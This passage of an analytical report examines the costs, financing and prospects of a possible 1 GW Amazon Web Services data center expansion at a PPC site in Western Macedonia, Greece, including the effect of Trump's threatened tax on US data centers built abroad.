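| €1.2 billion | PPC, 2025 | Power plants to supply the expansion |
| €8 billion | Euro2day, May 2026 | Construction of the whole 1 GW |
| Over €20 billion | Euro2day, May 2026 | Servers and other IT systems for 1 GW |
| Over €30 billion | Euro2day, September 2026 | Everything, including the first phase |

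The €1.2 billion for power plants is separate from the €1.2 billion that PPC plans to spend on the first phase. The €5.4 billion appears to cover only the additional 700 MW, not the full 1 GW. That would be about €7.7 million per megawatt, about the same rate as PPC's 2025 estimate of €2.3 billion for the first phase. Adding the €2.3 billion and the €5.4 billion gives €7.7 billion, close to the €8 billion that the press later reported for construction.

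The €30 billion total is plausible if AWS fills the site with AI servers. The servers would cost €24 billion at about €30 million per megawatt of IT power, and construction would bring the total to €32 billion. Servers would make up three-quarters of that, and Amazon would buy most of them abroad. Euro2day expects an expansion to take 6 to 10 years, so the spending would be spread out.

PPC's share is harder to estimate. At the €4 million per megawatt it has budgeted for the first phase, the expansion would cost PPC €2.8 billion. Goldman Sachs forecasts that PPC's net debt will be about three times EBITDA in 2030. Borrowing the full €2.8 billion would raise that to 3.8 times, above PPC's own limit of 3.5, before the new buildings earned any rent. PPC would probably need to find a partner, issue new shares or cut other parts of its investment plan.

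### Why Amazon might want the capacity

A 1 GW site with one landlord, industrial land and an adjacent 400 kV substation is rare in Europe. London, Dublin, Frankfurt and Paris are short of grid capacity for new data centers. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin in 2022. That year, the Greater London Authority warned that new housing in parts of west London might have to wait until 2035 for electricity, partly because data centers had reserved so much of it.

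Amazon also knows the Greek power market. It described itself as the country's leading corporate buyer of renewable energy in 2025, Proto Thema reported. It would be expanding a site where it already had staff, fibre and a working relationship with PPC, which is usually easier than starting elsewhere.

However, Amazon could respond to a shortage in Dublin or Paris by building somewhere other than Kozani. France exports a lot of nuclear power and has offered developers sites outside the capital. In 2024 Amazon announced a €15.7 billion investment in data centers in Aragon, in northeastern Spain. Greek customers alone wouldn't use a full gigawatt, and those that must keep their data in the country can use the much smaller Local Zone in Athens.

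If AWS wanted a full cloud Region in Greece, it would need separate sites, so it might prefer to build its next Greek data center elsewhere.

AWS would also have to decide about a year and a half before PPC is due to finish the first phase, so it wouldn't yet know whether PPC can build on time. AWS chief executive Matt Garman told AFP that the company has a fairly clear picture of long-term demand when it commits large sums, Ta Nea reports. Demand is harder to predict for capacity that would connect in 2031. In the same interview, Garman predicted that some start-ups worth perhaps a billion dollars would fail.

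### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On 20 November, Trump made an ambiguous threat against American companies that build data centers abroad. He first said the government wouldn't allow it, then said companies could do it, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them." According to Mollman, his reason was that "China will take all of them."

The Finnish project Trump singled out may be Google's. He didn't name the company, but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finland in September. The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing but published no policy that day.

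Trump would have trouble imposing the tax by himself because the Constitution gives Congress the power to levy federal taxes (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Many Democrats campaigned on restricting data centers at home, so they have little reason to help Trump bring more to the United States.

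The administration could try to use export controls instead, because AWS would need to ship advanced American chips to Greece. A loose precedent is the administration's 2025 agreement to let Nvidia sell certain chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a similar charge on a company equipping its own data center.

New chip rules, separate from the tax, came out in the same week. Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* describes them as restrictions on remote access to advanced American chips, meant to limit China's use of the chips. Trading Center's *Trump minaccia una tassa sui data center all'estero* lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as the countries facing added licence requirements, and Greece is not among them.

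A few days later, Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens 'huge tax' on data centers abroad* still called the tax a political threat with no specific proposal behind it. Garman was waiting for details in the AFP interview, which Ta Nea published on 2 December. He saw good intentions in Trump's remarks and said AWS works closely with the administration. El Espectador's *Jefe de la nube de Amazon rechaza sustituir a nuevos empleados* adds that he didn't answer when asked whether AWS would change its plans abroad. The company had just opened data centers in Chile and was planning to expand in India. PPC had not responded publicly by early December.

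The threat matters more for the expansion than for the first phase, because AWS has committed less to it and can postpone it more cheaply. Even a low tax could exceed the rent. For illustration, a 10% tax on €24 billion of servers would cost AWS €2.4 billion, roughly three years' rent for the whole 1 GW at the starting rent Eurobank assumes (about €80 per kilowatt of IT power per month). Because neither the tax's rate nor its legal basis is known, AWS has good reason to ask PPC for more time in May.

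### Who else might take the space

In May, Euro2day reported that PPC had talked at various times with Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, as well as Amazon. It also reported that two American companies in advanced talks had shown interest in two sites of 1 GW each. Amazon was presumably one of them. PPC hasn't named the other, and expressing interest before anyone has discussed rent commits a company to little.

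Any American replacement would face the same threat of a US tax. A European or Middle Eastern company might not, but few of them could fill 700 MW. Neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI computing power, might want the space. Many carry heavy debts, and Garman warned that even a small shortfall in their cash flow could put them in difficulty. Although he competes with them, his warning is reasonable, and PPC would want much stronger payment guarantees from a neocloud than from Amazon.

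Portugal has a comparable project at Sines, next to another closed coal power station. Euro2day puts its capacity at 1.2 GW, its construction cost at €3.5–4.2 billion and Microsoft's investment in computing equipment there at $10 billion. The project suggests that large technology companies will take space at a former coal site far from the usual hubs. It also competes with the site in Western Macedonia, since a company choosing between them could get capacity at Sines before 2031.

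### Whether the first phase makes sense without the second

The first phase doesn't depend on the expansion. The estimated return of about 11% a year before tax includes nothing from a second phase. The €5.75 billion regional plan of 2025 also included only the first 300 MW.

AWS could also use the first phase on its own, most likely to run AI models for customers across the region. Power would be easier to arrange than at 1 GW, because the converted gas unit could cover the site's average load on a winter night.

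Western Macedonia would lose the most if the site stayed at 300 MW, because about half of the permanent jobs that PPC forecasts for the region depend on the expansion.

AWS's reason for declining would also matter to PPC. If AWS simply preferred another country for its next data center, the first lease would be unaffected, but if it declined because of an American tax, that tax could also apply to its servers in the first four buildings.
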